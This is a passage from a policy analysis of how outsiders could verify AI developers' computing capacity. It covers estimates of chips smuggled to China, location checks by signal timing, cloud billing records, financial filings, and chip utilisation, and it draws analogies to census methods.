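Two inventories of an operator's chips, plus records of the shipments between the two dates, could support a similar check. In its simplest form, this is the calculation nuclear inspectors use to find material unaccounted for. Dividing the chips by age, as Hill's method does with people, would add little because the share of departures on record would vary greatly with age. Operators mostly scrap old chips and have no reason to conceal it, while smugglers want the newest ones.

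Serial numbers make the statistical step unnecessary anyway, but neither approach would find a warehouse that the operator had left out of both inventories.

One of the largest smuggling allegations is based on a comparison of this kind. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The remaining 50,000 or so might be in China, but they might also be in storage or with a legitimate buyer.

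### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3% of the world's stock and about a third of China's.

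Epoch estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, its researchers collected allegations from indictments and press investigations and adjusted them:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of allegations that are true / share of smuggling detected

The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Evidence |
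|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Import records and Nvidia's inventory |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | Alleged diversion, $250 million |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 | Alleged diversion, $140 million |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | US plea deal |

In the largest prosecution, the US accuses several people at the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million of servers reached China, but also that the front company sent most of its servers there. Epoch therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, where the evidence comes from the press, Epoch's range starts at zero.

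The estimate depends even more on the assumed detection rate than on these cases. Epoch uses a median rate of 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, that rate would imply 1.1 million smuggled H100-equivalents, compared with about 350,000 at 80% detection and 2.8 million at 10%. Epoch gives the top of its range as 80% in one place and 60% in another. After discounting doubtful allegations, its export-based estimate has a median of about 530,000.

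At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplies the number of black-market vendors by the number of chips each sells, following a method that researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had used for 2024. The model allows for 38 to 150 vendors that year, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are roughly 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, or 120,000 chips. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. Its full simulation gives 169,000 for 2024 and a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for both years together.

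The vendor data are thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the quantities that sellers stated implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Its overall estimate for 2024 ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch compares the three in H100-equivalents:

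| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weak confirmation, since Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch's own two approaches also share some cases. If investigators had lists of serial numbers from both ends of the trade, they could count the chips that appear on both lists and estimate how many appear on neither, which is how the Post-Enumeration Survey estimates how many people the census missed. But Epoch can't tell how many of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China came from the Supermicro scheme.

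Customs records provide evidence that does not depend on a guessed detection rate. A legal shipment should appear as an export in one country and an import in another. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This gap is consistent with smuggling. An exporter who breaks the rules has a reason to mislabel the goods, but the importer has less to hide because selling restricted chips is legal inside China.

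At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference of $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The true number could be much lower, since some servers contain no AI chips and smugglers may declare marked-up prices. Countries also differ in how they record goods that pass through a third port. Still, in October 2026 Malaysian officials intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

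C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, searched trade data and six months of government records and found a consistent pattern of chip movement. The group says its total is almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of smuggling to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times (2026), *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). His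 admission confirms that chips are being smuggled, which few researchers doubted, but does not narrow the estimates of how many.

### Resale and location checks

Legal resale causes the same problem on a smaller scale. A company that sells used chips to another company in the same country needs no export licence, and neither company has to announce the sale. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) notes that export controls give no oversight of chips after the first sale. Demand for older chips has remained strong, so large owners have had little reason to sell. If that changed, second-hand sales could become an important part of the count of a developer's chips.

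Changes in the law also affect which chips are recorded. The US government decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) expected this to ease Chinese companies' shortage of computing in the short term. Licensed chips would appear in Nvidia's accounts as sales to China. Nvidia had received licences but had shipped no H200s to China by January 2026.

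A verifier who could query each chip for its current location would not need a record of every transfer. Similarly, in the 2020 census check, the Census Bureau used the number of foreign-born residents because it could not tally 75 years of arrivals and departures.

The most promising technique measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

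maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within a 10-millisecond round trip is therefore at most about 1,000 km away by cable, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. Someone could still fool the server by copying the chip's secret key and answering from another machine.

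Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared signal timing with inspections, satellite positioning and other methods. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only signal timing and physical inspections met their standards for security and accuracy. In each of more than ten million simulated scenarios, signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. The researchers would still use inspections to follow up suspicious results.

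Congress has not yet made location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require them for advanced chips that leave the United States. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and lawmakers are negotiating whether to add it to the annual defence bill. On the day of Huang's testimony, the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

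Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could implement the requirements.

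The law might produce weaker evidence than signal timing can provide, because the draft also accepts company attestations and periodic inspections and would let the Commerce Department choose among the methods. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. As the draft is worded, the requirement would cover chips already abroad only if somebody transferred them again.

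Some governments already check particular shipments. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since 2025. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts a Reuters report that US authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to end up in China. These measures give investigators leads, but they cover too few chips to supply the entries missing from a ledger.

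### Work that moves while the chip stays put

A developer can use chips in another country without importing any. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Fortune (2025) summarised. A developer with a fast internet connection could have sent the data instead.

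The training text and the finished parameters are small enough for either method. In the earlier example, a model with 390 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, the text takes up 60 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives. The finished parameters, at two bytes each, take up less than one terabyte. Training requires 10,000 H100s for 100 days, but the chips can stay in Malaysia throughout.

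Renting chips abroad separates three facts that usually go together in a census: where the chip is, who owns it and who uses it. Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. A count by location would assign the chips to Malaysia, a count by ownership to Singapore and a count by use to China. All three are correct, but only the third can be used to check the developer's report. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership rather than use.

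A location check based on signal timing cannot show who is using a chip or for what purpose. As Tech Policy Press argued in a critique of chip tracking, a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

As of early 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to remotely rent restricted chips located abroad, subject to sanctions screening and limits on certain uses. Epoch leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate. At the December hearing, Scott said it was unacceptable that Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

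Rental does leave a commercial record, because the cloud company bills for the time. Heim and Egan proposed in 2023 that US cloud companies report every six months how much computing they had contracted to each region. These reports would be close to a migration record for computing work, but they would omit cloud companies outside the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China is using computing unless providers identify their customers.

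### Where the ledger is still useful

Smuggling, like other transfers, does not change the world total of chips. It causes errors in the counts for the companies that lost the chips and the country that received them. Epoch AI assumes that no smuggled chips came from the largest cloud companies, the cloud company CoreWeave or the developer xAI, because most known routes run through server makers and small cloud companies in Asia.

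The table applies Epoch's smuggling range to its approximate figures for stocks at the end of 2025. The five largest owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The figure for China is the sum of legal imports and domestic production.

| Ledger | Recorded stock (million H100-equivalents) | Error from smuggling |
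|---|---|---|
| World | 20 | None |
| Five largest owners | 14.2 | Too high by 0.5%, if a tenth of smuggled chips came from them |
| Smaller owners outside China | about 3.2 | Too high by about 21% of the record (9% to 50%) |
| China | about 1.2 | Too low by about 35% of the true stock (19% to 57%) |

Even under the table's pessimistic assumption, smuggling is a minor source of error for the largest American chip owners, much smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch's chip prices. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from such companies, so smuggled chips should hardly affect a ledger for either. Renting abroad need not affect the ledger either, if the cloud companies also report their foreign data centres.

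The balance is much less reliable for the small cloud companies of Southeast Asia. If Megaspeed's missing processors did go to China, a ledger based on its imports would overstate its stock by more than half. Outsiders would need physical inventories or location checks of such companies' chips before they could use a ledger to test what the companies or their customers report.

A balance built from public records cannot put a useful ceiling on a Chinese developer's computing capacity. A developer with 20,000 recorded H100-equivalents could double its capacity by acquiring 3% of Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips, and it could rent more abroad. The size of known black-market orders suggests a practical limit. Vendors described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips and one of 2,000, while a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100s. But the Supermicro case alone involved more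 than twice that many chips, so a large buyer might not have to assemble a cluster from small orders.

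## Which developer used the chips

When demographers estimate the population of the whole United States, they can ignore moves from one state to another, because every departure is also an arrival. For a single state, those moves become two more entries:

state population = births − deaths + net international migration + arrivals from other states − departures to other states

The United States keeps no register of such moves, so demographers infer them from tax returns and other indirect records. But the Census Bureau has extended demographic analysis to states and counties for children under five, who have had the least time to move. The 2020 census undercounted them in every state and in more than four-fifths of the counties analyzed, according to the Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Experimental Estimates of State and County Undercounts and Overcounts*. The Bureau considers the estimates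 experimental, and it left out counties with fewer than 1,000 young children.

A chip ledger has the same difficulty with rentals and resales when it covers one company instead of the world.

A total can also be nearly right when many of the records behind it are wrong. The follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census failed to count 18.8 million people correctly, according to *Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census*, HispanicAd's repost of the Bureau's announcement. Duplicates, other mistaken records and people the Bureau had added by statistical inference offset nearly all of these omissions, so the net undercount was only 782,000. Demographic analysis yields only the net figure. Similarly, an analyst who credited 300,000 chips to the wrong developer would still have the correct total for the industry.

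The survey and demographic analysis gave different results for people aged 18 to 29. The survey showed undercounts of 2.25% for men and 0.98% for women, while demographic analysis showed overcounts for both, except for men in its high series. This may be partly because the survey leaves out college dormitories, where many people of that age live. Two estimates of one developer's computing can differ in a similar way if only one includes, for example, chips that a partner runs for the developer.

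### Owning chips and using them

In its ownership data, Epoch AI credits a rented chip to the cloud company. It assigns ownership informally, and outside investors may legally own part of a data centre that it credits to a technology company.

Epoch AI divides Nvidia's chips among owners by starting from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It splits that half using analysts' estimates and compares the result with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, which was growing quickly because of AI. Epoch therefore raised Meta's share for 2025 to about 13%.

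In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing capacity five developers were using at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
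| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval. It did most of its work in two data centres of its own in Memphis, which together held about 550,000 H100-equivalents, so little had to be guessed.

The intervals are widest for the two developers that share chips with a parent company. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. But that half includes running DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and the other half includes recommendation systems and other work outside DeepMind. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's share was slightly under half of the total. Most of the uncertainty is about how Google divides its chips, so an exact count of them would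 not remove it.

The interval for Anthropic's estimated capacity is 875,000 H100-equivalents wide. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform 2.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, or 27 times California's threshold. A 90-day run at the threshold would use less than 3% of Anthropic's median capacity. The estimates are precise enough to show that Anthropic had less computing capacity than OpenAI at the time, but an outsider could not use them to detect an undeclared run at the threshold.

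### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years, which it gave as the electrical power of its data centres. Epoch converts power to computing with a division:

H100-equivalents = total power / power needed per H100-equivalent

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically needs about twice the power of its chips, to run the servers, network and cooling. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 would support about 1.4 million H100s. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so Epoch also has to assume a mix of chip generations for each year:

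| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | Epoch AI's estimate (H100-equivalents) | Implied kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1.1 |

OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year while its computing roughly quadrupled. An analyst who multiplied the 2025 power figure by the 2024 computing per unit of power would get 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about 30% below Epoch's estimate.

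Epoch compared this result with press reports that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily over the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, which would supply 7.9 billion chip-hours. The reported spending then comes to about $2.03 per chip-hour, a plausible rental price. Epoch used a range of plausible prices and also found the two approaches broadly consistent.

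This test is weak because the price can vary so much. At $1.50 per chip-hour, $16 billion would pay for an average of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, but at $3 only 600,000. The power figure also came from OpenAI, and the spending figure describes OpenAI's costs. Agreement between them is evidence that OpenAI's numbers are consistent, but a demographer would want the second figure to come from the cloud companies.

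The evidence for Anthropic was more mixed. In an internal memo, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen towards the end of the year, which would reconcile the two figures, since the bill reflects average capacity over the year and the memo gives capacity in December. The memo's figure was also a competitor's estimate. Epoch had firmer evidence for one site, an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, but that is less than half of Epoch's median estimate for the company.

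### What cloud companies record

A cloud company knows which customer rented which chips, so its records could replace much of this guesswork. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what such companies collect, using public privacy policies and interviews with large and small providers:

| Kind of record | Examples | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
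| Identity | Name, billing address, payment details, internet address | Yes, by giving false details |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between machines | By altering the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Individual machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | By altering the work, probably at a cost in speed |
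| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | Not applicable, because providers do not normally inspect it |

All the providers collect the first three kinds, and some collect the fourth. Billing records alone are enough to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. Measurements from the chips give a closer figure, but it is still an upper limit because some of the operations may have served another purpose. Heim and colleagues called this calculation "compute accounting", the narrower sense of the term.

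The records also contain clues about what the chips were doing. In 2024 a large training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks. The chips exchanged data with each other regularly but sent little to the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns, and one classifier distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy on data from more than 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

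Heim and colleagues doubt that this would carry over directly to commercial data centres. Researchers mostly generated the labelled jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and no customer was trying to hide anything. Even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a cloud company classifies 10,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs above a legal threshold. It would flag about 19 of those 20, along with about 500 jobs that are not.

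The records would not normally show which model a job trained, what data it used or whether the developer kept the result. Some chips have a secure mode that could let a customer prove one fact about a job without exposing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated such proofs for commercial use.

A developer could also divide a run among suppliers. Suppose it needs 10^26 operations, or 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If it used four cloud companies in turn, each would record only 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues would therefore have each company also estimate the rate of computing, since each would still see 32,000 chips at work for about three weeks. If the developer rented 8,000 chips from all four at once, both the rate and the total at each company would be a quarter of the true figure. Someone would have to combine the four companies' records to find the run. Traffic between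 sites might help, because cloud companies meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters.

### Who can demand the records

The US government began to require some of this information in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. The rule that the department proposed in January 2024 would not have covered American customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the duties to the domestic customers who use the most computing.

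President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The customer-identification proposal also rested on a January 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect, but the department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. Without one, officials have to use a subpoena or similar legal demand for particular records, so they need some reason to look.

European and Californian rules put the reporting duty on the developer. A regulator therefore receives the developer's figure but not the cloud company's, which it would need for a worthwhile comparison.

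A developer could voluntarily authorise its suppliers to confirm its chip-hours to a verifier. Financial auditors do something similar when they write directly to a client's bank to confirm a balance. The verifier would still need to know which suppliers to ask.

### Several suppliers for one developer

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic's October prospectus for a stock-market listing. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it made a series of deals with SpaceX during 2026. It has built software that assigns its work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips across these suppliers, so no single supplier's log would contain all of Anthropic's work.

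The SpaceX deals also moved computing capacity between two competing developers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of the two Memphis data centres, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is about half of SpaceXAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 and a quarter of Anthropic's. The chips' location and owner did not change, so neither a location check nor an ownership ledger would show the change in user. Google has also rented capacity from SpaceX. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers, so the company that owns a chip may not know who is using it.

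A two-way table, with owners as rows and users as columns, can keep track of such deals. Demographers use the same layout to record moves within a country, with origins as rows and destinations as columns. In this invented example, the figures are thousands of H100-equivalents:

| Owner | Used by developer X | Used by developer Y | Other uses | Total owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 300 | 100 | 400 | 800 |
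| Cloud B | 200 | 0 | 300 | 500 |
| Developer Y | 150 | 250 | 0 | 400 |
| Total used | 650 | 350 | 700 | 1,700 |

Developer X owns no chips but uses the most. Developer Y owns 400,000 chips, rents out 150,000 of them, and rents 100,000 from others, so it uses 350,000. An analyst who forgot to subtract the 150,000 would credit Y with 500,000 and count those 150,000 chips twice.

The table also helps to locate errors, because both parties to a rental report it. If Cloud B reports renting 200,000 chips to X, but X reports renting only 120,000 from Cloud B, the verifier knows which contract to examine. Comparing Chinese import records with Malaysian export records works the same way. This check doesn't work for the 250,000 chips that Y both owns and uses, because only Y reports their use.

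Inference by a partner is harder to place in the table. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers and shares some of the revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI does not control those chips, and OpenAI's power figure presumably leaves them out. Epoch estimates that including them would raise OpenAI's computing by around 25%, or 50% at most. Using the median estimate for the end of 2025, 25% is about 440,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models in a similar way, and including their chips would have a similar effect on Anthropic's total.

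A verifier can count the partner's chips or leave them out, as long as the developer's capacity and its declaration are treated the same way. If the capacity included the chips but the declaration left out the work done on them, the residual could look like a large undeclared project. For a check on training compute, it is simpler to leave out both the chips and the work, if the partner confirms that it used the chips only for inference. The developer would also have to declare any output from those chips that it used as training data, since European rules count the computing that generates private synthetic data.

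### Suppliers with a stake in the customer

Cloud companies are less independent of the developers they supply than hospitals are of the census. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In one quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its Anthropic investment than from its advertising business. An agreement caps Amazon's stake at 12%, and Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

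The conflict of interest extends to the chip suppliers. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults. Epoch derives its count of Google's chips from Broadcom's revenue, so one of the main outside records now relies on figures from a company that would lose money if Anthropic defaulted.

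These ties could give a supplier a reason to protect Anthropic, but to hide chip-hours, a cloud company would have to leave them off its invoices, which would reduce its reported revenue, or bill for them under another name. Employees in both companies' finance departments might notice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic and might benefit if a regulator caught it breaking a rule. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these suppliers could "gain insight" into its computing needs and use the information against it.

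A supplier's bias as an investor would matter more if the supplier answered only general questions, because it could interpret them in the developer's favour. A verifier could reduce this risk by asking for the original billing records, which the supplier created before anyone questioned the training figure.

Google is a harder case because it designs many of its chips, owns them and uses them to train its own models, so no other company invoices DeepMind for a training run on them. Outside companies can still supply evidence about the total, since Broadcom knows roughly how many chips it delivered and an electricity company knows how much power a site used. But the split between DeepMind, Google's other products and cloud customers is in Google's internal records. Heim and colleagues argue that any rule should cover computing that a company supplies to itself, since a developer could otherwise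 avoid the rule by owning its data centres. Such a rule would oblige Google to report, but the report would still rely on Google's own records.

Anthropic is moving partly in the same direction. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, outside partners will provide buildings and power and manage data centres for it. It will lease some of its chips from a new company, funded by banks and the investment firm Blackstone, that will buy them from Broadcom. The lessors could confirm how many chips they supplied, and the data centre managers might have power and maintenance records. But a lessor that owns the chips but doesn't run them is unlikely to know what they were computing, so verifiers could lose some of the detailed usage records that an ordinary cloud company keeps.

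### Financial filings as evidence

Anthropic's prospectus is a source of evidence. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company amended it on 2 November 2026 to add results for July to September. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in those three months. US law penalises companies that mislead investors in such documents. An accounting firm must also audit the annual results, but *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the new quarterly figures were unaudited.

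To estimate chip-hours from the bill, an analyst has to divide it by a price, as Epoch does with Nvidia's revenue. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing under short-term commitments, which, according to the filing, cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the two prices, which are both assumptions. The calculation also treats the whole bill as chip rental, which probably makes all three results somewhat too high.

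| Assumed long-term price per H100-equivalent hour | Assumed short-term price | Average capacity in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $2.50 | 2.4 million |
| $2.00 | $4.00 | 1.7 million |
| $3.00 | $5.00 | 1.2 million |

The highest result is twice the lowest, so the range is about as wide, in relative terms, as Epoch's 90% interval for Anthropic at the end of 2025. A verifier who could read the contracts would know the prices and could produce a much narrower range.

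Without the contracts, the bill is more useful for tracking growth. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI compares spending in the latest quarter with the $433 million spent in all of 2023. But Epoch also reported that by May 2026 the price of a chip-hour had risen by around 30% that year. If spending quadruples while the price rises by 30%, the customer gets only about three times as many chip-hours.

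Some of Anthropic's contracts require payment even if it leaves the chips idle. The bill therefore reflects the chip-hours available more closely than the chip-hours used, so an analyst should compare it with declared work plus idle time.

News reports on the filing also show how easily costs can be miscategorized. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of the year, and another $2.4 billion as the cost of serving customers. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller total for all computing and infrastructure in the same six months. The $9.7 billion may be the entire research budget, including salaries. An analyst who used it to estimate research computing would get a figure higher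 than Anthropic's total spending on computing.

The amended filing also lists $895.4 billion in future commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. At least $121.3 billion of this is for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). An analyst can't convert these sums into present capacity, because they cover many years and Anthropic can cancel some of the other agreements or has yet to meet their conditions. The commitments do help identify the suppliers, because a company that hid a multibillion-dollar contract from investors would risk a fraud case as well as a dispute with an AI regulator.

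Filings are less useful for developers that are part of larger companies. Google and Meta publish their capital spending, but not how much of it they spend on AI chips or how much of the resulting capacity their AI laboratories use.

Even for Anthropic, an accurate computing bill could include a large undeclared training run, because the total does not separate training from inference. A run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, only 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the quarter.

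## How much of the computing was training

A chip-hour has no fixed value in operations, whereas each person adds one to both the census count and the demographic estimate. At full speed an H100 would perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, but Baker and colleagues put utilisation at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. An H100-hour could therefore represent anywhere from fewer than 4 × 10^16 operations to more than 3 × 10^18.

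Demographers have a milder version of this problem when they estimate a town's population by multiplying the number of occupied homes by the average household size. That average is usually between two and four people, and utilisation varies far more. A verifier with a perfect count of a developer's chip-hours would still need to find out how fast the chips ran and how much of the work was training.

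### Why utilisation varies so much

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. Developers therefore process many texts together, so the chip can use each parameter many times after fetching it once. Enskat and Wiesner measured the effect in almost 3,000 short training jobs on six kinds of chip in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026). On Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, utilisation averaged 0.4% with one text at a time and 28.1% with 128.

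Inference usually has lower utilisation than training because a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each token. Serving many users at once raises utilisation, because the chip can then use one fetch to produce a token for each of them.

Large training runs process enough text to avoid this bottleneck, but they lose time when thousands of chips exchange results or when a breakdown forces a restart. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reported 56.3% utilisation for a model with a trillion parameters. Some recent figures are much lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining, the long first stage of training, and 18% after including the slow periods that follow restarts. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at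 Nvidia, found an average of about 20% over two weeks of training on a group of the company's clusters, compared with the 35% to 50% usually considered healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads on those clusters had utilisation data, so the true average could be different.

The table applies these figures to the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours:

| Utilisation | Basis | Operations |
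|---|---|---|
| 18% | Beam, including restarts | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 20% | Average on Nvidia's clusters | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 40% | Assumption in the earlier examples | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 56.3% | Trillion-parameter model, 2022 | 4.9 × 10^25 |

The highest result is three times the lowest, even though the number of chip-hours is exact. All four results are above the European threshold and below the Californian one, so a regulator could classify this run without knowing its utilisation. A run half as long would fall below the European threshold at 18% or 20% utilisation, but not at 40%.

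Utilisation also depends on which operations a developer counts. The Beam figures use the rule of six operations per parameter for each token, applied to the parameters that are active. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, adds a term for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text:

operations per token = 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × heads × head size × text length

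Heads are attention units that work side by side, and head size is the number of values each one handles per token. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, and its heads together handle 8,192 values per token. The attention term then adds 15% to the total for texts of 8,192 tokens, and about 245% for texts of 131,072 tokens. An analyst who used the short rule for a run on long documents could therefore miss most of the operations. For inference, the benchmark replaces 6 and 12 with 2 and 4.

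### Number formats

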